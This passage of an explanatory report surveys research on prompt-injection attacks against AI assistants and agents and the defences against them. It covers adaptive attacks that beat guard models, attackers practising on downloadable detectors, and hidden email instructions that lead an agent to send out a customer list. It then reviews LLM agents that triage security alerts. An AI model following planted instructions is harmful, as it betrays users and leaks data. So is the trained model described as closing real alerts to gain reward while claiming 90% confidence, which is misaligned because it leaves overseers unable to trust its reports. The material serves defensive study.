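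| Text rules and a model screening the input | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Ordinary code checking the output | Never |
| All of these together | Never |

The defence most like a guard model broke first. The one that lasted longest had scored no worse than 0.05 after 25 rounds, so a short test would have made it look nearly perfect. Scores usually stayed close to zero for a long time and then jumped in a single round, so a long run of low scores is weak evidence of safety.

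The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, so no wording in an attack can stop it from blocking a match. Deep and colleagues ran it three times alone and three times with the other defences, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

However, the scoring program searched for nearly the same strings as the filter, so a reply that passed the filter was very unlikely to be scored as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that had been altered or paraphrased. The experiment shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, which was predictable from its code, but it does not show that the secrets were safe.

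The combination without the output filter also did better than the headline suggests. In 5,000 attacks, 23 replies leaked something, but none scored above 0.10. A single complete secret scores 0.30, so no reply contained one. Several imperfect defences together may therefore have protected the secrets as well as the filter did, although this is based on one run.

Filtering replies is easier than guarding an agent, because the filter can compare each reply with a short list of strings that must never appear. Nobody can write an equivalent list of forbidden actions for an email assistant. Sending the customer list to an outside auditor is correct if the user asked for it and a serious breach if a stranger did, and the two tool calls may be identical. Code can't check what the user meant, though it can check facts about a call, such as whether the recipient is in the company directory or a payment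 exceeds $500.

The result should therefore carry over where a company can define the danger by the action alone, but it carries over badly where the danger depends on context. An agent also has more ways to leak a secret than a chatbot does, so it would need filters on its emails, web requests and files as well as its replies.

### Using a model to check the output

When an exact list is impossible, a model can inspect the output instead. The best defence in Bayoumi and colleagues' study marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder, and has the same model reread its answer in a new context without the user's message. This keeps the attacker's wording out of the check, but the attacker can still try to obtain a harmful answer that the check misses.

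In the static test on Qwen, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time after the two changes to the prompt, and adding the output check reduced this to 9.7%. When attackers had ten attempts, the success rate rose to 45% on Qwen but only 12% on Llama. The check depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own answers, so a team needs to test the check on the model it plans to use.

The defence also made the models refuse more harmless requests. On 250 harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 10% to 20% on Qwen and from 8% to 26% on Llama. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Checking only the output might therefore keep much of the protection with fewer wrong refusals.

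An earlier version of the defence used a classifier to decide which prompts needed protection. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train the assistant itself to ignore injections. Nasr and colleagues tested defences of this kind and attribute their failure to training on fixed or weak attacks. Earlier research on image classifiers found that training helps against adaptive attackers only if the developer keeps generating strong new attacks against the model during training.

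Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, tried to train the model's internal response instead of its wording. They take a clean prompt *x* and a version *x*′ with an injection. Both end with the same few tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The training makes the activations at those tokens match, by minimising

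*L* = Σ ‖*h*(*x*′) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²,

where *h* stands for the activations of the model in training, *h*₀ for those of the original model, and the sum covers every layer and each shared token (typically about six). If the two sets of activations match, the model begins its answer in nearly the same state as if the injection were absent.

Shah and colleagues compared activation training with answer training, which teaches the model to reproduce its answer to the clean prompt. On one static benchmark, injections succeeded against the open model GPT-OSS-20B 30% of the time after activation training and 4% after answer training. When an attacker was trained specifically to beat each version, injections succeeded 37% of the time after activation training and 57% after answer training. Activation training did better against adaptive attackers on most of the five models, but neither method protected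 Gemma-4-E4B. All the tests used single answers, so they don't show how an agent with tools would behave.

Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it harder to hijack. A study by He and colleagues compared two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training examples. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The team used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The strongest of these hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 47.5% of cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5%.

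The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of the three other comparisons, which used another model or another training method. But there were only 40 test tasks. In the main comparison, 19 were hijacked with the larger collection and 11 with the smaller, and the other differences were one or two tasks each. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The experiment also compared the larger collection with a smaller one rather than with no training. The results are good evidence that the number of attacks is a poor measure of training quality, but weaker evidence that adding attacks does harm.

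He and colleagues suspect that the tools kept finding the same trick in new wording. To test this, they broke each collection down into techniques and scored, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early. The team's own system, PIPETTE, gives the attack tool an extra reward of

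*r* = *s*(1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and *E* is how well known techniques explain it. A successful attack therefore earns more if its technique is new. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.6. After training on its attacks, three models lost at most 10% of the 40 tasks to attackers who made about 250 attempts per task. The trained Qwen3-4B also finished slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

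*SecPO* (2026) reports a similar improvement on a larger model. Its developers generated strong attacks through repeated attempts and trained Qwen3.6-27B on them. In AgentDojo, attacks with 800 attempts per task had an 8.8% success rate against the trained model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The highest rate among three adaptive attacks was 13.3%. The developers ran these tests themselves, but at the scale that defeated earlier defences. Training now seems able to make attacks much harder, provided the training attacks are strong and varied.

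### Fewer attempts, less feedback and better models

Defenders can fairly object that these tests are harsher than real life. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually can't watch the agent read it, and may not know which detector the company uses. A search that typically needs 20 to 46 attempts to succeed would take weeks at one email a day. A blocked attempt may also alert the company, whereas in the tests by Nasr, Deep and Bayoumi a failure only used up one of the attacker's attempts.

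This objection is strongest when the attacker has to practise on the real target. But anyone can download Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard or ProtectAI's classifier and practise against an exact copy, with full access to its scores and no risk of an alarm. The attacker must then guess the rest of the system, and a wrong guess can make the attack fail. When Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each one once on Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. A company that uses a popular detector with a popular assistant loses much of this protection, because its system is easier to guess.

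Hiding the replies seems to help less than limiting attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. The fixed prompts had succeeded on 11. Alarms should hinder an attacker more than hidden replies do, but only if somebody investigates them. An injection that passes the screen but that the assistant ignores raises no alarm.

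Defenders can adapt too. Google describes a continuous programme in which specialists attack its Workspace products and the company uses their findings to update its defences. This shortens the useful life of an attack, but a new attack can still succeed before the defences are updated.

Frontier models have also become much harder to hijack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August 2026 tests found that automated direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of the model. In its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls that model significantly more robust than Sol. Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark by the security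 company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised the card, gives Mythos 5 an adaptive attack success rate of 0.41% in coding, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures come from tests that used different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Their meaning also depends on what they count. OpenAI's percentages are shares of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance of success per attempt would have a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Anthropic's coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% result is excellent if it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, but if it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, up to about 82% of the scenarios could have had at least one successful attack.

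The most demanding recent test comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of the attacks people wrote for a Gray Swan contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this to mean that human testing may be close to its limit. But replaying old attacks on a new model is a static test, even if the people who wrote them were adapting at the time.

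Kurakin and colleagues instead used 16 AI agents that worked in pairs and shared notes. Together, the agents could make up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. They tried to make the target model call an unrelated but harmless tool, such as one that records a user's blood pressure during a tutoring task. Because the tool was harmless, the model could not resist the attack by recognising danger, so the test measured whether it ignored instructions from the wrong source. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, with all defences outside the Gemini models switched off.

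| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon is far more resistant to attack than the older Gemini models and the open ones. It looks invulnerable when a weaker model attacks it, but attacks by a copy of itself succeed in a third of the scenarios. A test result therefore depends on the strength of the attacking model and may go out of date when a stronger one appears.

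The attackers also improved with experience. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without a prepared list of techniques, it succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 attempts. When the agents could reuse what had worked in earlier scenarios, they succeeded in 95%. A real attacker with many targets could learn the same way.

The results probably overstate the danger to a complete product. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo cases, the team attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences switched on and succeeded in six cases, with up to 25 attempts per case. That test also used a different attacking model and openly harmful goals, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the outside defences.

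### What to put behind the screen

A persistent attacker will sometimes get past both the screen and the assistant, so the system also has to limit what a hijacked assistant can do, most simply by giving it fewer permissions. An assistant that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them. If it also has to send replies, ordinary code can restrict it to people already in the conversation. The hidden instruction to send out the customer list would then fail even if it got past both models, because the assistant couldn't open the list or write to the attacker's address.

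These limits work best when they fit the current job, because permissions that cover everything a worker might ever need leave an attacker plenty to use. They also have to be in software that the assistant cannot change. Deep and colleagues recommend keeping passwords and tokens out of the model's prompt and having a separate service perform the sensitive operation. The model cannot reveal a password it has never received, although a hijacked model could still misuse the service.

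A more thorough approach separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads outside text. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find this week's invoices in the inbox and forward them to the accounts department.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: search the inbox, pick out the invoices, forward them to accounts.
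2. A second model reads the emails. It has no tools and can only return information to the program, such as whether a message contains an invoice.
3. The software that runs the program records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each tool call, that software checks the call against fixed rules, for example that a recipient's address must come from the user or the company directory and not from an email.

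An instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the email. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so cleverer wording won't help an attacker add a step.

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their experiments because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they had chosen. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on that study, so this is not an independent endorsement, but the reasoning is easy to check. Nasr and colleagues also warn that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. For example, a request to do whatever is on a to-do list cannot be fully planned until something has read the list. MELON raised its false alarms on these same tasks.

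CaMeL also cannot guarantee that the information is true. An attacker's email could still cause the reading model to label a fake invoice as genuine, and the program would forward it to accounts as planned. The separation protects the choice of actions much better than it protects the content of a summary or recommendation.

Human approval can cover some of what remains, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. The request should show the recipient, amount or file taken directly from the tool call, because a hijacked assistant that writes its own explanation can make a bad action sound reasonable. Even accurate details may not be enough. Many of the injections that succeeded in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office procedure, and a busy person might approve them for the same reason the agent followed them. Approval works best when requests are rare and the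 person knows what the user originally asked for.

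## Triaging intrusion alerts

Most alerts that reach a SOC come from rules that watch servers, laptops and accounts, and most are false alarms. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou placed researchers in a university SOC as entry-level analysts, who saw people handle large numbers of similar alerts while switching manually between search tools and internal systems that don't work together well. A triage model is supposed to take over some of this work.

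### One alert from start to finish

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, follow one alert about a successful login to a mail server. In outline, the procedure is as follows:

1. The model receives the alert, which gives the rule that fired, the account, the internal address behind the login, the time and a severity of 3 out of 15.
2. It searches the SIEM's logs for activity around that time. It finds seven successful logins to the account from the same address within three minutes, no failed logins and none from outside the network.
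3. It weighs the explanations. Seven logins in three minutes is too fast for a person, so a script may be using a stolen password. But a mail program that keeps reconnecting would leave the same trace.
4. It closes the alert and records its reasons: one account, one internal address, no failed attempts and no link to an attack.

The alert was harmless, but the records don't prove it, because an intruder who already controlled the user's computer could have produced the same ones. Triage is therefore mostly a decision about how much evidence is enough. Closing an alert should require more evidence than escalating it, because a person reviews an escalated alert but may never look at a closed one again. The procedure also depends on the logs being accurate, and attackers can write to some of them.

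### A day of 10,000 alerts

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day, 20 of them real. A model escalates 95% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones.

| | Escalated | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts (20) | 19 | 1 |
| False alerts (9,980) | 200 | 9,780 |

The model passes 219 alerts to people and closes one real one. It handles 9,799 of the 10,000 alerts correctly, an accuracy of about 98%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly all the alerts are false. A program that closed every alert would be 99.8% accurate and miss every attack. A SOC needs to know how many real alerts the model closes and how many alerts it leaves for people.

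Whether one missed alert is acceptable depends on what the team could do without the model. At ten minutes each, 219 alerts take about 37 hours, or a day's work for five people. Reading all 10,000 in a day would take more than 200 people. If five analysts picked 219 alerts at random, they would find a real one on fewer than half of days. For such a team the model is a large improvement, even though it misses an alert that a team with time to read them all might have caught.

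An intruder also often sets off several real alerts in one attack. If the model closes one of five, the SOC may still catch the intruder, but if it closes the only one, the SOC has no alert left for that attack.

### A single prompt or a fixed workflow

In the simplest arrangement, the model is given only the alert. *Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models this way on 178 alerts from a laboratory network, 104 of them real. Several models caught most of the real alerts, but the best F1 score came from a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of the alert. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on labelled alerts, while the language models were given no examples. However, a working SOC has plenty of past decisions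 to train such a classifier on, and should try that first for routine alerts.

The models were much worse at rating an alert's priority. Rieger and colleagues treated the severity assigned by the detection software as the correct priority, so a low score means that a model disagreed with the software but doesn't show which was right.

A fixed workflow gives the model more evidence. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026), the workflow starts with a summary of the network alerts from around the time in question. A model then chooses up to four queries from a prepared list, can add one of its own, and picks keywords to search the other logs. Ordinary code runs the searches. A second call to the model summarises the results, and a third either gives a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or requests one more round.

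The team tested this with an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". They paired it with half an hour of web server logs from either an attack that included password guessing or a quiet period. Each model ran 100 times on each set of logs. For comparison, the models also judged the alert from the opening summary alone. The table shows the percentage of runs.

| Model | Attack, summary only: "malicious" | Attack, summary only: "uncertain" | Attack, workflow: "malicious" | Quiet period, workflow: "benign" |
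|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 99 | 94 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 0 | 81 | 52 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 65 | 95 | 85 |

Eilertsen and colleagues' figures show that only Gemma always called the malicious runs benign when unaided, although their text says all the models did. The others mostly answered "uncertain", which was sensible given a vague alert and a few counts, and in a SOC that answer would send the alert to a person. The workflow's main benefit was to turn these uncertain answers into correct verdicts by finding the evidence, including 286 failed logins to one account.

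GPT-5-mini detected the attack in every run, but it also gave an uncertain verdict on the quiet period every time, so it would have saved the analysts no work. The experiment used only one alert and two sets of logs, so the 100 runs measure how consistent each model is, not how many kinds of attack it can recognise.

A fixed workflow is easy to inspect and gives people obvious places to intervene. In *LanG* (Abdennebi, Kara and colleagues, 2026), an open-source platform, a person must approve the classification before the model analyses the logs, and must approve any new detection rule before the software installs it. But a prepared list of queries can't cover every lead.

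### Agents that choose their own queries

An agent decides what to look up next after each result. This makes it more flexible, but it can also fail by looking in the wrong place, and many benchmarks don't test for that.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) introduces SIABench, which supplies a recording of the relevant network traffic with each alert. On 100 alerts, half of them real, GPT-5 was right 98% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96%. On a second set of 35 alerts, each model caught four of the five real ones. With only five real alerts, a single miss lowers the detection rate by 20 percentage points, so the second result is not very informative.

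ExCyTIn-Bench, from Microsoft, makes the agent find the evidence. According to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, it contains 57 tables of logs covering 44 days and eight attacks. The agent must work out how the tables are organised, query them and answer a question, with partial credit for correct steps along the way. In the original tests the average score was 0.249 out of 1 and the best 0.368. Those scores are out of date, since Mayoral-Vilches's largest model has done much better on a test of the same kind. ExCyTIn-Bench also asks for facts about an incident and not for a decision to close or escalate. (CyberSOCEval, similarly, asks questions about evidence it provides.)

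ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues released in October 2026, tests the search and the decision together. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and selected 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them connected to an attack. The agent, which has no access to the correct answers, receives one alert and can look up related alerts, search for an account or address, count events, look for unusual patterns and identify machines.

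The team compared five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, and then built a sixth, AIDA. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | What the model does | Real alerts closed (of 225) | False alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three queries, then decides | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next query | 116 | 15 |
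| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 | 69 |
| AIDA | Has separate agents propose, challenge and decide | 7 | 12 |

The simplest of the five methods did best, but it still wrongly closed 40% of the real alerts. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens and wrongly closed 70%.

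### How the investigations failed

Tsegai and colleagues reviewed the records of all 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern was that ReAct closed 98.6% of the real alerts when none of its queries returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean only that the agent searched for the wrong address or the wrong hour, but the agents often treated it as a sign that nothing had happened. About a third of the missed attacks (211 of 602) came from investigations that never retrieved a record.

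Self-review introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the model had found no new evidence and had only reinterpreted what it already had.

The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating one, although wrongly closing an alert is the more serious mistake. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

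The five methods shared a model but failed on different alerts, and only 26 of the 225 real alerts were missed by all five. A SOC that escalated every alert flagged by at least one method would catch 88% of the real alerts, but it would also escalate 14% of the false ones, or about 1,400 on the day of 10,000 alerts.

### Dividing the work among several agents

AIDA uses three agents to address these failures. The Strategist chooses the queries and must commit to a verdict. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge decides or orders another round of searching, up to a limit of three. In the mail-server case, the Strategist gave a verdict of escalation with 95% confidence, the Adversary objected that the records contained only successful internal logins, and the Judge closed the alert.

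The instructions given to the first agent, the Strategist, seem to matter more than the argument among the agents. On a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them real, the Strategist alone missed four real alerts and escalated five false ones. The full system also missed four but escalated only one false alert, using more than five times as many tokens. The Strategist's instructions state that wrongly closing an alert is worse than wrongly escalating one, that an empty search doesn't show an alert is harmless, and that traces of an attack tool in the alert itself are enough to escalate it. A SOC could try those instructions with a single agent before running all three.

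The benchmark is also easier than it looks, because two rules about faulty web requests produced 220 of the 225 real alerts and no false ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have beaten AIDA, with five misses and no false escalations. A real SOC could not rely on this method, because harmless web errors are common, but its success here shows that the scores mostly measure detection of noisy web scanning. AIDA missed four of the five real alerts that came from anything else.

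A second test, on another simulated network, was more encouraging. It included password cracking, data theft and other later stages of an attack, and AIDA caught 19 of 20 real alerts with two false escalations. On the 300 alerts, AIDA did about as well with Qwen3.5 9B, an open model small enough to run locally, as with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it caught only about one in ten real alerts.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the work by subject. One agent classifies each alert, specialised agents gather evidence on matters such as unusual logins or new accounts, and a last agent writes the report. The system escalates an alert if any specialised agent recommends it. On alerts from working SOCs, the F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.61 with a single prompt, 0.66 with one agent using tools and 0.78 with CORTEX. The reported false-positive rates were 29.8%, 24.9% and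 14.2% respectively. These are vendor figures, since several of the developers work for the security vendor Fluency Security.

CORTEX took two and a half minutes per alert, compared with 45 seconds for the single agent. The paper doesn't report recall, so a buyer can't tell how many real alerts CORTEX closed. If 14.2% is the share of false alerts that it escalated, it would leave about 1,400 false alerts for people to review on the example day, which is far too many for five analysts.

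### Triage rules that change over time

Whether an alert is harmless depends on the organisation and can change as the organisation does. For example, an alert about a connection to a known malicious address needs attention until the firewall blocks that address, and is routine afterwards. In *REFINE*, Chen, Long and Wang (2026) describe a system for keeping up with such changes and test it on alerts from a large company's security operations centre.

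REFINE stores its triage rules in a document of a few thousand tokens that people can read and edit. A language model writes the first version from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them. It then applies the rules, studies its mistakes and revises the document repeatedly. The aim is to find the rules *S* that

maximise accuracy(*S*), subject to recall(*S*) = 1,

so REFINE rejects any version that closes even one real alert among the 100, however much work it would save. If no version passes, all alerts go to people.

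Chen and colleagues then tested the rules on 150 later alerts of each kind. The last column is calculated from their published accuracy and recall, which are averages of three runs.

| Kind of alert | Real alerts among the 150 | Recall | False alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 100% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | 76% |
| Password-hash theft | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 98% |

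Perfect recall on past alerts did not guarantee perfect recall on later ones. REFINE wrongly closed about one in five of the real alerts about suspicious programs, while two competing methods closed about half. The perfect score in the last row is based on only five real alerts, and a system that missed 45% of such alerts would still catch all five about one time in 20.

Recall here also measures agreement with the company's analysts. If they habitually closed alerts for some type of real attack, REFINE would learn to close them too, and its score would not drop.

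After deployment, people check a sample of the closed alerts. A single missed attack or a significant fall in accuracy triggers a new round of learning. Each round starts afresh from recent decisions, because old ones may reflect conditions that no longer hold. The approach is sensible, but Chen and colleagues report no results from running the whole cycle.

### What analysts ask models to do

Vendors increasingly sell AI that runs a SOC on its own, but Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that there is little evidence of how practitioners use such tools. The best-known study, described in SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*, is a ten-month trial by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with 45 analysts at the security company eSentire. The analysts used GPT-4 mainly to interpret technical alerts, edit reports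 and analyse malware, and they kept the important judgements for themselves. According to SecurityBrief UK, only 4% of their prompts asked for a direct verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and people may ask for more verdicts as models improve, but later studies report similar attitudes. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners and found that most of them valued models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries of threat intelligence. A majority rejected them for detecting and analysing incidents, and over-reliance was a central concern. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that practitioners see AI as an aid rather than an independent worker.

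These are opinions and habits, so they don't show how well a model would triage alerts. They matter to anyone introducing a model, because analysts who distrust it may repeat its work and save no time.

The analysts have some reason to be cautious even about summaries. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a field study of an AI assistant in a working SOC, cites an earlier experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Summaries that people and the model wrote together took less effort and were easier to read. A triage model can therefore escalate the right alert and still mislead the person who reads its summary.

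### Trials of Microsoft Security Copilot

Microsoft ran the main controlled trials of a commercial product, its assistant Security Copilot, so all the figures in this part come from the vendor. An early trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found 35% higher accuracy and 30% less time per task, but IT administrators' work differs from triage. A study of live SOCs, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), found that organisations that adopted Copilot resolved incidents 30% faster. The study acknowledges that these organisations may also have hired analysts or bought other software at the same time.

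The most useful trial is Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), which tested an agent that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono, who works at Microsoft, randomly assigned 167 outside analysts to three groups, each of which triaged 25 emails. One group worked unaided and another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons. The third received the emails in the agent's order, with suspected attacks first, but didn't know an AI was involved.

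In the headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent made no mistakes and closed every harmless email so that people read only the rest. With an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, which Bono considers close to its real performance, they found 3.1 times as many in a queue with more malicious emails. Most of the gain came from the emails people no longer had to read. Recall was 70% with this less accurate agent and 79% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate drop in recall.

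Bono also tested whether analysts trust the agent too much. The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted errors, giving some malicious emails a "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts who worked unaided. When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, the two groups made about the same number of mistakes. Analysts seem to check the agent's verdict more carefully when it calls an email malicious than when it calls one safe.

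Bono takes this as an argument for letting the agent close harmless emails on its own, which the product already does. If people mostly agree with a benign verdict when they can see it, having them check the email adds little. But the unaided analysts caught 83% of the same malicious emails, so a second look could be worthwhile if the verdict is hidden. Hiding it would also produce more false alarms, because the unaided analysts wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless emails.

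### When a model may close alerts alone

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured what happens when a model closes alerts freely. Canale simulated a large company's computer systems with 26 kinds of attack and gave the models alerts that earlier software had already filtered. Gemini 4 reduced false alerts from 33 a day to about three, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected. An older, cheaper Gemini model did the same for 17. Gemini 4 was one of the newest models available, so better models alone have not yet solved the problem.

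In the second arrangement, ordinary code decided what the model was allowed to close. The code keeps a risk score *r* for each account, device or service. When a new warning sign of weight *w* arrives, the score becomes

*r*′ = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*),

so two signs with a weight of 0.5 each give a risk of 0.75, and a third gives 0.875. The score halves every six hours if nothing else happens. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to people, as do certain rare and severe warnings. The model can close any other alert, but only if it reports at least 90% confidence that the alert is harmless.

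In three simulated runs, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached people whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the remaining 25 and reduced false alerts from 18 a day to six. It closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. In three new runs, it missed four of the 23 attacks that would reach people only if it left an alert open.

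Limiting the model's authority clearly helped, but part of the improvement came from better filtering before the model. The simulation is easier than real conditions because every system keeps complete logs that the software can link together. On a set of real login records, Canale's software found the attackers' activity only once without exceeding ten false alerts a day.

Training can also make a model close too many alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alert, −1 for closing a real one, 0 for sending a false one to a person and 0.5 for sending a real one. If an alert has a probability *p* of being real, the average reward is 1 − 2*p* for closing it and 0.5*p* for sending it to a person. Closing therefore has the higher average reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, which is far too high a risk for a SOC to accept. On kinds of attack that the model had not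 seen in training, it wrongly closed 36% of the real alerts before the reward training and 43–86% after it. Canale can't prove that the reward caused the increase, but it is the likely cause. The model also reported 90% confidence in every answer, so a confidence threshold gave no protection.

A SOC can reasonably let a model close common, well-understood alerts when the records explain the activity, for example as an approved maintenance job. It should not let the model close an alert just because its searches found nothing, or close any alert about an administrator's account or another target where a single missed attack would be disastrous. People should handle new kinds of alert until the SOC has enough decisions to test the model on. Closing should also be reversible, so that a later warning about the same account reopens the earlier alerts.

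### Checking the closed alerts

The usual audit has people investigate a random sample of closed alerts, but random sampling is bad at finding rare mistakes. On the example day, the model closes 9,781 alerts, one of them real, so a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if people checked 3,000 closed alerts and found no real ones, they could not rule out that just under 0.1% of closed alerts are real. On this day, that would be about ten alerts, or half of all the real ones.

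Auditors get more from their time by concentrating on risky closures, such as those that follow empty or failed searches, have low confidence or involve important accounts. A small random sample is still useful for finding mistakes that nobody expected.

The SOC can also stage harmless imitations of attacks and count how many of the resulting alerts the model escalates. Canale's design allows for such a test every night. If the model escalates all 59 of 59 alerts, the SOC can be 95% confident that the model's recall on attacks of that kind is above 95%. The result doesn't apply to other kinds of attack, so the SOC has to keep changing the imitations.

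Reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see the model's, because wrong "not malicious" verdicts often misled the analysts in Bono's study. They also need a record, like the one AIDA keeps, of the queries the model ran, with searches that failed marked separately from searches that found nothing.

The model's written reasons help reviewers only if they are short enough to read. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to give three to five brief points instead of a long chain of reasoning. To choose the points for the training examples, they measured how strongly each step affected the probability of the correct answer and kept those with the most effect per token. They report faster answers and accuracy 4.1 percentage points higher than with long reasoning. But a short, relevant reason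 can accompany a wrong verdict, as the planted explanations in Bono's trial did, so the reviewer has to compare it with the logs.

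## Protecting the triage model from instructions planted in logs

Like a guard model, a triage model reads text written by strangers. When somebody sends a request to a company's website, the server records the page requested, the text that identifies the browser (the user agent) and sometimes whatever the visitor typed into a form. A failed login leaves the attempted username in the log. The sender chooses all of this text. If the request looks suspicious, the SIEM raises an alert, and the triage model reads the text as evidence.

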